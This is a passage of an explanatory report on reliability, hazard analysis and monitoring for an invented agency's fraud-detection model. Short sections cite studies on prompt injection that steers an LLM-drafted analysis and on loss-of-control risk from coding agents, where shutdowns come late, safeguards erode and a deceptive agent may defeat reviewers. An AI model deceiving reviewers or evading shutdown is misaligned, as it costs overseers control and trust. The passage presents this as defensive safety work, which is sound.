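Suppose the average delay time at the agency is 90 days, and a defect is equally likely to cause a breakdown on any day after it appears. With inspections every 30 days, about 15% of defects would cause a breakdown before anyone found them, compared with 57% with inspections every 180 days. If each inspection misses 30% of the defects present, these figures rise to 24% and 68%. Wang reports that inspections were imperfect in almost all the case studies that used this model.

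The warning period also depends on who is looking. In Wang's example of a car's exhaust pipe, if a support bracket rusts through, the driver gets almost no warning before the exhaust falls off, but a mechanic who looked under the car could have noticed the rust weeks or months earlier. If the bolts work loose, the driver may hear noise and feel vibration for days or weeks. Caseworkers and engineers similarly notice different defects, so removing the caseworkers could eliminate the warning period for some faults even if the engineers are as careful as before.

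Other faults, such as the misread blank field, never give a warning, so an inspection could only shorten the harm.

### Testing the assumptions

Little's law holds as long as the long-run averages are stable, even if faults don't arise independently and whatever pattern the delays follow. If there were one software release a year and each introduced two faults at once, the expected number of extra false flags would still be 760 or 9,760.

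If faults arise independently at a constant rate, two or more are active at once about 0.3% of the time when the average delay is 14 days, and 26% of the time when it is 180 days. Making the delay 13 times as long therefore makes overlaps more than 90 times as common. Faults that arrive in pairs, rather than independently, overlap even more often.

Faults can do more harm together than separately. Suppose an honest claim normally scores 0.5, and each of two faults adds 0.12. With one fault the claim scores 0.62 and the agency pays it, but with both it scores 0.74 and the agency stops the payment. In the disasters Reason studied, each cause was likewise necessary but not sufficient.

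The constant failure rate comes from hardware and transfers badly to software. Relays wear out, and engineers can estimate how often by studying thousands of similar ones. In Compliance points out that this approach doesn't work for systematic failures such as programming errors. The agency's form caused a fault because somebody redesigned it, so "two faults a year" describes how often the agency changes something and makes a mistake. The rate would probably jump in a year when the agency replaced its computer system, as Michigan did in 2013.

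A fault is also harder to define in a predictive model. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate, since even a properly working model makes some mistakes. This supports treating each of the agency's faults as an extra percentage of false flags. But nobody can tell from a single false flag whether it came from a fault or is part of the model's ordinary 2% error rate.

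The total harm from a fault may also grow faster than its duration. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) uses the age of a coating defect as a substitute for its unknown severity. The harm from a stopped benefit payment may also get worse with age, since missing one week's money can mean borrowing from a friend and missing six months' can mean eviction. If the daily harm rises in proportion to a fault's age, the total harm rises with the square of its duration. A fault that lasts 180 days then does about 165 times as much harm as one that lasts 14 days, compared with about 13 times if the daily harm were constant.

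In that case, the average delay is no longer enough to predict the harm. If half the faults last 10 days and half last 350, the average is still 180 days, but they do nearly twice as much harm as they would if they all lasted 180 days.

Finally, discovering a fault doesn't stop the harm. Robodebt's averaging continued for years despite legal advice against it. For such cases, *W* has to include the time between discovery and repair. A repair can also fail. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) notes that most delay-time models assume maintenance leaves a system as good as new, although some allow a chance that it remains as bad as before. If one in five of the agency's repairs failed, and each failed repair took another 180 days to discover, the extra false flags would rise from 9,760 to about 12,200 a year.

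### Rare triggers and patient attackers

Some faults do all their harm at once. Suppose the agency's model flags everyone who claims from an emergency shelter, because many people there have the same address. On average, one flood every ten years brings 20,000 extra honest claims from shelters in a single month. The fault causes an average of 2,000 false flags a year, but in most years it causes almost none. When a flood comes, the share of honest claims flagged that month rises from 2% to about 21%. A detection delay of 14 days might be too long to help most of the people affected. The agency would do better to test the model on invented flood claims beforehand.

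This would be hard to foresee from ordinary accuracy figures. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) measure reliability as the chance that a model misclassifies a random input, weighted by how often each kind of input will occur in use. In the flood example, the error rate rises tenfold because the claims change, even though the model stays the same.

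Attackers cause a different problem because they can choose when to act. Reason's best-known image shows safeguards as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the holes open and close at random, and that the model emphasises chance over deliberate action. The test-interval formula similarly assumes that the need for a safeguard is independent of whether it is working. A fraud ring, however, can keep looking until it finds a hole.

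Suppose a ring submits a few small claims each week to check whether the agency's limit on bank accounts is working. If the agency tests the limit once a year, the ring has about an 18% chance of finding it broken during the year. Monthly tests reduce that only to about 16%, because a limit that fails usually stays broken long enough for the ring to discover it in a weekly check. For a ring that arrives at a random moment, monthly tests reduce the chance from 10% to 0.8%. More frequent testing gives the ring that checks weekly less time to use the gap, but making the limit less likely to fail would protect the agency better.

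Harm can also speed up as attackers share what they find. If most of the Instagram takeovers came late in the 44 days, finding the bug halfway through would have prevented far more than half of them.

### What the records would need to contain

To replace the invented numbers, an organisation would need to record when each fault began, when someone noticed it, when engineers repaired it, what revealed it and how many cases it affected. The start date is often the hardest to establish, because engineers may have to run old cases through earlier versions of the software to find when the answers changed.

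One organisation would also need many years of records to estimate its fault rate well. If the agency found six faults in three years, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 4.4 a year. Estimating it to within about 25% would take roughly 60 faults, or 30 years at the assumed rate of two a year, by which time the pipeline would have changed completely. Several agencies could pool their records, but only if their systems and definitions of a fault were similar.

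The faults missing from the records are a more serious problem. Suppose the agency has two faults a year, which take an average of 180 days to discover, and a hidden fault has the same chance of being discovered each day. If the agency keeps records for one year, about 43% of the faults that begin during the year will still be hidden at the end. The others will have an average delay of only 87 days, because the faults that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing. An analyst who relied on these records would estimate about 2,700 extra false flags a year, when the long-run average is 9,760.

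Reporting delays make early records even less reliable. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which concerns outages in machine-learning services, describes a model that allows for the time between the first sign of a failure and the report of it. The expected number of faults reported by time *t* is

*K* × (1 − (1 + *λt*) × e^(−*λt*))

where *K* is the total number of faults and *λ* is now the rate of detection. If *λ* is 0.02 a day, people will have reported only 26% of the faults after 50 days. A simpler model without the reporting delay would give 63%. A quiet first two months are therefore weak evidence that a new system is sound. The formula also treats *K* as fixed, although each change to a pipeline can add new faults.

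Existing incident records cover only parts of the question. The nuclear data classify causes, and Microsoft's incident study shows how often people rather than monitors reported a problem. Wu recorded how long failures lasted, but only for 22 failures in one person's system. Cases such as Instagram's (44 days) and Michigan's (22 months) became public because they did so much harm, so they cannot show how long a typical fault lasts.

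An organisation could also measure some of its delays by planting errors and timing how long anyone takes to notice them. It could run the test before and after removing its caseworkers to see how much the delay grew. But it would learn only about the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

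## Analysing the whole system for hazards

Somebody has to think of an error before anyone can plant it, and hazard analysis is a procedure for thinking of what could go wrong. It covers the model and the software, staff and affected people around it. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a held benefit payment may not matter much to a claimant with savings but can be disastrous for one whose rent is due.

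### Why testing the model is not enough

Whether a wrong prediction causes an accident depends on the rest of the system. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose camera model fails to detect a passenger in the doorway. If a pressure sensor also controls the door, the passenger is safe. The danger also depends on the type of mistake, which a single error rate does not show. Dong and colleagues point out that a car that mistakes a red light for a green one is in danger, while the opposite mistake only wastes time.

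Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Investigators found that the car's system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path, and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses this case to illustrate the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Robodebt's software also averaged incomes as its designers intended.

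### Three methods

Engineers have several ways to trace the path between a fault and an accident. Three common ones start from different information.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A design and a list of its parts | A table of how each part can fail, with the effects and a priority score |
| Fault tree analysis | A design and one accident to prevent | A diagram of the combinations of events that would cause it |
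| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The losses to prevent and a map of who controls what | Commands that could be unsafe, their causes, and rules to prevent them |

In FMEA, analysts rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings. The invented agency might rate a false flag 7 for severity, 8 for frequency and, because caseworkers clear most false flags, 2 for difficulty of detection, which gives a score of 112. Without caseworkers, the same model's false flags might rate 9 for difficulty of detection, which would raise the score to 504. The scores are only a rough guide to what to fix first, since a score of 504 does not mean 4.5 times as much harm as a score of 112.

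A fault tree works backwards from an accident. Suppose an honest claimant loses a month's benefit only if the model flags the claim, a caseworker fails to clear it, and no appeal succeeds within the month. If the careful reviewers miss 20% of the 19,800 false flags, and appeals come too late or never for 80% of those people, 3,168 claimants a year lose a month's money. Without reviewers, two events are enough to cause the accident, and the number rises to 15,840.

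Dong and colleagues use this kind of calculation in reverse, to find how accurate a model has to be. If the agency would tolerate 1,000 such cases a year, the share of honest claims its model wrongly flags would have to fall from 2% to 0.63% with reviewers in place, or to 0.13% without them.

These figures are valid only if the caseworkers' mistakes are independent of the model's, and in Michigan they often were not. A fault tree also requires someone to specify the accident in advance.

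### Safety as a control problem

Leveson developed STPA for accidents that do not begin with a broken part. Analysts treat the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, that issue commands and receive feedback about their effects. In Dobbe's summary, a controller needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a working picture, or "model", of the process it controls. This need not be a predictive model. Accidents often happen when the controller's picture no longer matches reality.

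The analysis starts with losses. The agency wants to avoid two: honest people losing money they are entitled to, and public money going to fraudsters. Next come the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- The agency withholds an honest claimant's payment and cannot restore it before the rent is due.
- The agency pays claims from a group in which it can no longer detect fraud, such as the city that changed its address format.

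Reversing a hazard produces a safety constraint, such as "the agency must restore an honest claimant's payment within seven days". The specific deadline matters because nobody can test whether a system acts "promptly".

### The claims pipeline with and without reviewers

The next step is to map the control structure. At the top of the agency, managers set the score threshold, the rule for flagged claims and the number of caseworkers. Below them, engineers train and release the model. The software scores each claim and holds the payment if the score exceeds the threshold, and a caseworker then confirms the hold or releases the money. Claimants, at the bottom, can explain their circumstances to the caseworker, who can pass information up to the engineers and managers.

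Managers and engineers keep all their powers if the agency removes the caseworkers. The software still holds payments, but only an appeals officer can release one. Removing the caseworkers affects the feedback more than it affects these powers.

| Feedback | With caseworkers | Without caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| From a claimant to someone who can release the payment | A phone call | A formal appeal, if the claimant makes one |
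| From individual decisions to engineers | A label for every flag | Labels from appeals and investigations only |
| From odd cases to engineers | Reports of repeated patterns | None |
| From workload to managers | A backlog when flags rise | A number on a dashboard, if someone watches it |
| From hardship to managers | Caseworkers' accounts | Complaints and press reports |

The agency can act as quickly as before, but it has lost much of its ability to observe the results. Most of the feedback it still receives depends on claimants knowing that something is wrong and having the time and confidence to challenge it. An organisation can draw this map before it removes anyone from the process, without knowing the model's error rate.

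### How a sensible command becomes unsafe

Analysts then consider four ways each command could cause a hazard. The table lists these for a command the software gives thousands of times a year and for one that managers may never have needed.

| Problem | "Hold this payment" | "Stop all automatic holds" |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | A fraudulent claim gets through because its address feature is zero | A faulty form keeps costing honest people their payments |
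| The command is wrong in the circumstances | A hostel resident loses a payment | Fraudsters collect money during a false alarm |
| The timing is wrong | The hold starts before the claimant has had time to reply | Managers act only after thousands of people have lost money |
| The duration is wrong | The hold continues after the claimant has proved their entitlement | Holds resume before engineers have repaired the form |

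The last step is to look for causes. A hold might continue too long because the claimant's documents went to a mailbox that nobody has read since the caseworkers left, so the agency's records still show no reply. Or the software might still require a caseworker's code to release a payment. In both cases, the model could have scored the claim correctly on the information it had. Testing the model on old claims would not reveal either problem.

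The agency could add a rule that every hold ends after ten days unless an employee confirms it. This would protect honest claimants, but if nobody had time to confirm holds, all 9,000 fraudsters the model catches could wait and collect the money. Analysts therefore have to repeat the procedure whenever they add a safeguard. Here it would show that the rule works only if some employees remain to confirm holds.

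Dobbe applies the same reasoning to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. Dobbe argues that officials would have identified the danger if their analysis of the process had included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health, and that they could then have required proper legal protection. This is plausible, but hazards are easier to identify after a scandal, and officials may ignore a known one, as they did with Robodebt.

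### Extending the analysis to data and training

Older methods of hazard analysis assume that engineers specified what each part should do. Engineers don't specify a learned model's rules in this way, so some causes of its mistakes lie in its data and training.

In 2022, Qi and colleagues introduced HILLS, which adapts a hazard analysis method from the chemical industry called HAZOP. In HAZOP, a team of experts combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" with each part of a process to imagine how the process might depart from its design. HILLS applies this method at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal structure. It also adds guide words for machine learning, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

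One example is an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, considering the words "no action" reveals the hazard of an erratic path, which might occur if the camera stops sending data. At the development level, considering "wrong label" reveals the hazard of low prediction accuracy. This is a latent hazard because something else has to turn the inaccurate prediction into a dangerous movement.

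At the agency, a wrong label in the training data is a latent hazard, and a wrongly stopped payment is a hazard. Caseworkers can prevent the first from leading to the second. Without them, a wrong label can cost someone their rent money after fewer further failures, so an organisation that removes reviewers has more reason to analyse how it produces its labels.

HILLS still relies heavily on judgement. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is subjective, and their way of linking hazards across levels works best when analysts happen to use the same words at each level. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect the levels, but they use made-up numbers.

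STPA had a similar gap. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied it to systems with learned components, and all but two analysed only the finished system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, also maps the people and steps involved in preparing data and training, testing and releasing a model. In their example of automatic emergency braking, a developer might leave an important goal out of the reward that the model learns to maximise. At the agency, analysts using DeepSTPA would examine the command "label this claim", and would class labelling a claim as fraud because a letter went unanswered as an unsafe use of it.

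The DeepSTPA team rated its own method as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more difficult. It did not have independent analysts try both methods.

HILLS and DeepSTPA also look for causes in the layers inside a model. *Planning for Mistakes* advises against this kind of detail in a fault tree, because engineers can rarely say exactly why a model made a mistake. The advice seems right for the agency. Analysing labels and releases could expose errors that affect thousands of claims, but a limit on how long a hold can last protects claimants whatever caused the wrong score. HILLS allows analysts to stop at a higher level if they can deal with all the hazards at that level.

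### Drafting the analysis with a language model

Because this analysis takes so much work, researchers have tried using language models for it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then used the model to help merge the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

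Some of the hazards were worth finding, such as the chatbot recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. The later steps also exposed a weakness in the researchers' own design, which included a dashboard to monitor the chatbot but made no one responsible for checking it. An organisation that replaces reviewers with a dashboard could easily make the same mistake.

However, Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn that developers without safety training may settle for a superficial analysis. They did not test whether the list of 1,159 hazards missed anything important.

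Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to make omissions less likely. Their software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of problem, and the language model has to fill it in or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip an entry for a listed command, but it can still leave a controller or command off the list. Across three systems (an emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing controls), the average number of unsafe commands listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. These counts do not show whether a longer list is more thorough or merely more repetitive.

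Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to their own tool. The hazards included an altered system description that steers the analysis, which is a form of prompt injection, and a report emailed with errors still in it. A pair of weaker models identified only three of the eight safety principles the team had derived for such tools, while a stronger pair identified all eight. This suggests that better models will produce better drafts, although the team scored the answers by searching for keywords. A person still has to judge which hazards matter, and someone reading hundreds of fluent entries is likely to show automation bias.

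### AI companies as systems

Researchers have also applied these methods to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed the safeguards around an AI agent working inside such a company and found that they could fail for human and organisational reasons as well as technical ones.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a generic AI developer that uses coding agents on its own software. They pieced together its controls from public documents, then used STPA and two related methods. With STPA, they found that staff might shut down an agent only after it had done harm. This could happen even if the shutdown command worked perfectly, because the warning might wait in a queue or the company might take too long to approve the shutdown.

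Another method is to check published plans for missing controllers and feedback. The plans named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could restrict it. They also described access rules without specifying who keeps them up to date. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have assigned these jobs without publishing this.

The third method is for finding ways that ordinary work can gradually weaken a safeguard. Staff might allow more exceptions, delete alerts that never seem to find anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers. Each decision could be reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards could weaken together. A reviewer might also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

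Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of this happening. The method for studying gradual change is meant for direct observation of people at work, but they had only descriptions of how the work should be done. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what a fraud ring or a deceptive AI agent might do. Their results are best treated as a list of things for companies to check.

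### Does hazard analysis prevent accidents?

Direct evidence is scarce. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which offers a guide to using STPA for AI, describes empirical work on analysing AI at the system level as surprisingly minimal. Most studies show that a method can produce a list of hazards, but do not show that organisations with such a list have fewer accidents.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA. Three groups of seven students each used all three methods, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the students wrote down.

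| Method | Share of all requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest. Per minute, it produced about 10% more than FMEA. The three shares add up to 100%, so each measures how much a method contributed to the students' combined output, not how complete its list was. A requirement that all the groups missed would not lower any of the scores. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because each one starts from a single known accident. Since the students worked in groups, the experiment had only nine sets of results.

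The best evidence from a working organisation is a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that an earlier analysis would likely have reduced the problems caused by the defects they found, and would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is Google's own judgement about what would have happened, and a defect is easier to recognise as important once it has caused an incident.

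The analysis takes a lot of work, though perhaps not for an organisation that is saving the cost of its reviewers. If the invented agency has six controllers with five commands each, analysts must examine 120 combinations of command and problem. If the Google engineers worked half-time, their project took about 800 hours. The agency's caseworkers spend 9,600 hours a year on flags, so an analysis of that size would equal about a month of that work. The agency would have to update the analysis after each major change, which would take less work than starting again.

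Disagreement between analysts is a more serious weakness. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. Some disagreement is only about wording. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' software reported complete disagreement between two models because they used different names for the same controllers. But if a team leaves the appeals office out of its control structure, it will probably miss every hazard that involves appeals.

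No method can guarantee that analysts will think of everything. In Wu's audit, most silent failures involved something no existing check was designed to cover. Structured questions can help analysts think of more hazards, but only for the parts and commands they have listed. HMRC's analysts, for example, might have listed "send travel records" as a command and still not asked what would happen if the records covered five years instead of one.

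### The case for doing it anyway

Defenders of hazard analysis mostly accept these limits. *Planning for Mistakes* argues that an incomplete but structured analysis is better than unstructured brainstorming or no analysis. Hong and colleagues add that people often call a problem unforeseeable when nobody tried to foresee it. On disagreement, Carlucci and colleagues reply that the methods cannot remove judgement but do record it, so others can see which controllers an analyst included and challenge the choice. Mylius, who defends STPA, accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and notes that an organisation can start with its most serious losses.

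To find missing hazards, Dobbe proposes to keep revising the analysis with information from audits, accident investigations and staff reports. Dobbe also wants the people a system could harm to take part. A claimant might point out at the first meeting that the agency's letters arrive after the deadline for answering them. But many of the staff reports come from caseworkers, whom the agency is removing. The agency should therefore carry out the analysis while caseworkers still work there and can describe the problems they fix but don't report.

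Disagreement between teams can help estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose two teams analyse the agency separately, one listing 40 hazards and the other 30, with 20 on both lists, so that together they have found 50. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally hard to find, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 20, or 60, leaving about ten that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to imagine is likely to be hard for the other.

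A better test would be to have analysts list the hazards before a system launches, set the lists aside, and compare them with the incidents of the next two years. This would measure how many failures each method had anticipated without the benefit of hindsight. To learn whether the analysis prevented harm, researchers would need to compare organisations that acted on such an analysis with similar ones that did not.

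## Monitoring a model when nobody checks each decision

A hazard analysis can list what might go wrong at the invented agency, but the agency also has to detect problems when they occur. If no caseworker reads the flags, it depends on monitors, which are procedures that track a measured quantity in a running system and raise an alarm when it leaves its expected range. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to correcting individual outputs as they appear.

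### What the agency can watch

The table runs from the cheapest measurement to the most informative.

| What the agency watches | A failure it reveals | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System health | A crashed server | Any wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Input data | A field that is suddenly zero in every claim | Fraudsters who have learned to look honest |
| Output rates | A faulty form that doubles the false flags | Two changes that cancel each other out |
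| Appeals and complaints | Wrongly stopped payments that people challenge | Missed fraud, and people who give up |
| Random audit samples | Any common error that an auditor can recognise | Rare errors, and errors the auditors share |

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while measurements of system health, such as processing time and memory use, stay normal. These measurements occasionally expose a data fault by accident. One engineer interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* noticed that a model was handling far fewer cases than usual and traced the drop to a feature that was arriving empty.

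Input checks would detect the redesign of the agency's form only if they counted zeros. Output rates are nearly as easy to record. One team in the same study expects its model to give a positive answer in about 5% of cases, and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign that either the model or the population had changed.

Appeals are the first item in the table that provides evidence of whether individual decisions were right, but they cover only the decisions people challenge. Estimating the error rate across all decisions requires an audit sample, in which people judge randomly drawn cases.

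### Two tests for drift

Drift tests compare recent data with reference data, usually from a period when the model worked well. The population stability index, long popular with banks for checking credit scores, divides the values of a feature into bands. Write *a* for the share of reference cases in a band and *b* for the share of recent cases. The index is the sum, over all the bands, of

(*b* − *a*) × ln(*b* / *a*)

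A band adds to the index only if its share has grown or shrunk. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. Suppose the agency applies the index to the age of claimants' bank accounts.

| Age of account | Reference share | This month's share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 1 to 5 years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
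| Over 5 years | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |

The total is 0.088, which counts as stable even though the share of new accounts has doubled.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't need bands. Write *F*(*x*) for the share of reference cases with a value of *x* or less, and *G*(*x*) for the same share of recent cases. The test uses the largest gap between them:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

If nothing has changed, *D* will exceed 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*)) only about 5% of the time, where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. In the bank account example, *D* is about 0.1. With 1,000 claims in each sample, the limit is 0.061 and the test raises an alarm, but with 200 in each, the limit is 0.136 and it doesn't.

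If the agency compared two full months, with about 83,000 claims in each, the limit would be under 0.007. The test would raise an alarm over a shift of less than one percentage point, which may harm nobody. An agency with a lot of data will usually care more about the index, because it measures how big a change is, while the test checks only whether chance could explain it. Testing many features also produces more false alarms, and an agency that tested 50 features every day at the 5% level would get two or three a day.

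### A harmful change that neither test detects

Suppose fraudsters abandon crowded addresses and new bank accounts, so that 3,000 frauds a year that the model used to catch now look ordinary. In the same year, a housing shortage pushes 3,000 honest claimants who used to look ordinary into crowded addresses, and they open new accounts. If the two groups swap features exactly, the number of claims with each combination of features stays the same, so the index and *D* are both zero. The model still flags 28,800 claims a year, but it now catches 6,000 frauds instead of 9,000 and wrongly flags 22,800 honest people instead of 19,800.

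An exact swap is unlikely, but a partial one could easily stay below an alarm level. Both tests measure only the inputs, but here the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer has changed, which engineers call concept drift. Few organisations seem to monitor it directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found only two of 94 sources that did.

Drift tests also raise alarms about harmless changes, and people are poor at guessing which changes those are. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, shifted to one side or overlaid with a zigzag line. Shifting a digit looks like the mildest of these changes to a person, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the network's accuracy.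 They argue that an alarm should depend on whether the model's error rate has risen, not on whether the data have changed.

### Adding up small deviations

Whoever sets up the monitoring also has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. The agency's model usually produces about 554 flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 24 due to chance. Suppose a fault adds another 24 flags a week. If the alarm sounds only when a week's total exceeds 626, three standard deviations above the usual average, it has about a 2% chance of sounding in any given week and would take 44 weeks on average to catch the fault.

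A cumulative-sum chart is faster because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. Write *x* for this week's flags and *S* for the running sum. Each week,

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − 566)

and the alarm sounds when *S* passes a chosen level. The number 566 is halfway between the normal average and the average with the fault. If the weekly totals are 578, 590 and 560, the sum goes from 0 to 12, then 36, then 30. In normal weeks it tends to fall, but it never drops below zero, so a long quiet period does not hide a later fault.

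| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 39 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 72 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks |
| 96 | 6.5 years | 8.4 weeks |
| 120 | 18 years | 10.4 weeks |

These figures assume that weekly totals vary independently around a steady average. Real claims rise and fall with the seasons, so the agency would have to subtract the total it expected for that time of year from each week's total.

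Each successive row adds two weeks of delay and cuts false alarms to about a third. With a single chart, the agency could reasonably choose the lowest level. With 500 charts for different cities and features, a level of 72 would produce about four false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop reading them. A level of 120 would produce about one every two weeks.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* describes a focus-group team that reduces false alarms by acting only when several signals change together, such as more blank values in a feature and a change in the model's predictions. This probably works for large faults, but it would have missed the city's change of address format.

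A chart's usefulness also depends on the quantity it adds up. In the housing example, a chart of weekly flags would stay flat forever, but a chart of errors found by auditors would eventually change.

### How many claims to audit

Suppose the agency wants to know if the share of honest claims its model flags has risen from 2% to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Write *p* for the usual rate and *r* for the raised one. The number of honest claims that auditors must judge is about

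(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)))² / (*r* − *p*)²

where 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 1,400. Among that many honest claims, the auditors would expect to find 28 false flags in normal times and 42 after the rise, and the agency would raise the alarm at 37.

The audit takes 28 days at 50 honest claims a day and 7 days at 200, not counting any investigation needed to establish the right answer. At 20 minutes a claim, judging 50 a day all year takes about 6,100 hours, nearly two-thirds of the time the caseworkers spent on flags. Judging 200 a day takes about 24,300 hours, far more than the agency saved by removing the caseworkers.

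An agency that cared only about false flags could judge far fewer claims by sampling only flagged ones. If the false-flag rate rose from 2% to 3%, the false share of all flags would rise from 69% to 77%, and the agency could detect that change by judging about 200 flagged claims.

Auditing only flagged claims cannot reveal missed fraud, however large the sample. If staff judged all 28,800 flagged claims correctly and found 6,000 frauds, down from 9,000 earlier, they could not tell whether fraud had become rarer or the model had become worse at detecting it.

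Auditing a random sample of all claims can reveal a rise in missed frauds, though only roughly. Among 1,400 claims, the auditors would expect to find 1.4 missed frauds in a normal year, and 5.6 if the yearly total rose from 1,000 to 4,000. An alarm triggered by four or more would detect that rise about 81% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It would detect a doubling only 31% of the time.

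This also requires very accurate auditors. In a sample of 1,400, the careful reviewers from the earlier example, who mistake 5% of honest claims for fraud, would report about 70 false cases, making the one or two real ones hard to identify. The agency would need a second reviewer, and probably a phone call to the claimant, before it counted a claim as fraud. The auditors should also not see the model's score, to avoid automation bias.

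### Checking the results every day

Managers are unlikely to wait 28 days before looking at an audit. If they apply the 5% test every day and stop at the first alarm, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall false-alarm rate rises well above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard test set to a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate stayed within 10% when they tested the data once, but soon exceeded it when they repeatedly tested the same growing sample. Dividing the 10% among all the tests fixes the problem but makes detecting a real change much slower.

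Their solution uses tests that remain valid however often anyone looks. A simplified version works like a bet. The agency starts with an imaginary £1. Each time an audited honest claim turns out to have been flagged, it multiplies its money by 1.5, which is 3% divided by 2%. Each time the claim was not flagged, it multiplies by 0.9898, which is 97% divided by 98%. If the true rate is still 2%, the bet is fair:

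0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9898 = 1

Someone who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the agency raises an alarm at £20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks after every claim indefinitely.

If the rate has risen to 3%, the money reaches £20 after about 1,400 honest claims on average, so daily checking adds almost no delay here. If the rate has risen to 4%, it takes only about 500, or ten days at 50 a day. Nobody has to guess the size of the rise in advance.

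The test in the paper is more general because it does not assume that anyone knows the old error rate exactly. It calculates an upper limit *U* on the original error rate, from cases judged before launch, and a lower limit *L* on the average error rate since then. The alarm sounds when

*L* > *U* + *ε*

where *ε* is the rise that the organisation is willing to tolerate. Each limit has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no more than the two added together. In one simulation, 1,000 cases put *U* about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. An agency looking for a one-point rise would need to judge many more cases than that before launch.

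Averaging since launch makes the test slow to detect a fault that starts late. If the agency's false-flag rate stayed at 2% for a year and then jumped to 4%, the average would take another year to reach 3%. The agency could instead start a new test every day and raise the alarm when any one of the tests signals a fault. But a 5% limit on each test guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 days apart on average. To raise that guaranteed average to a year, the agency would have to wait until one of its bets reached £365, and detecting a rise to 3% could then take about 2,750 claims, or 55 days at 50 a day. Larger rises take less time to detect on average, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that it applies to deployed models.

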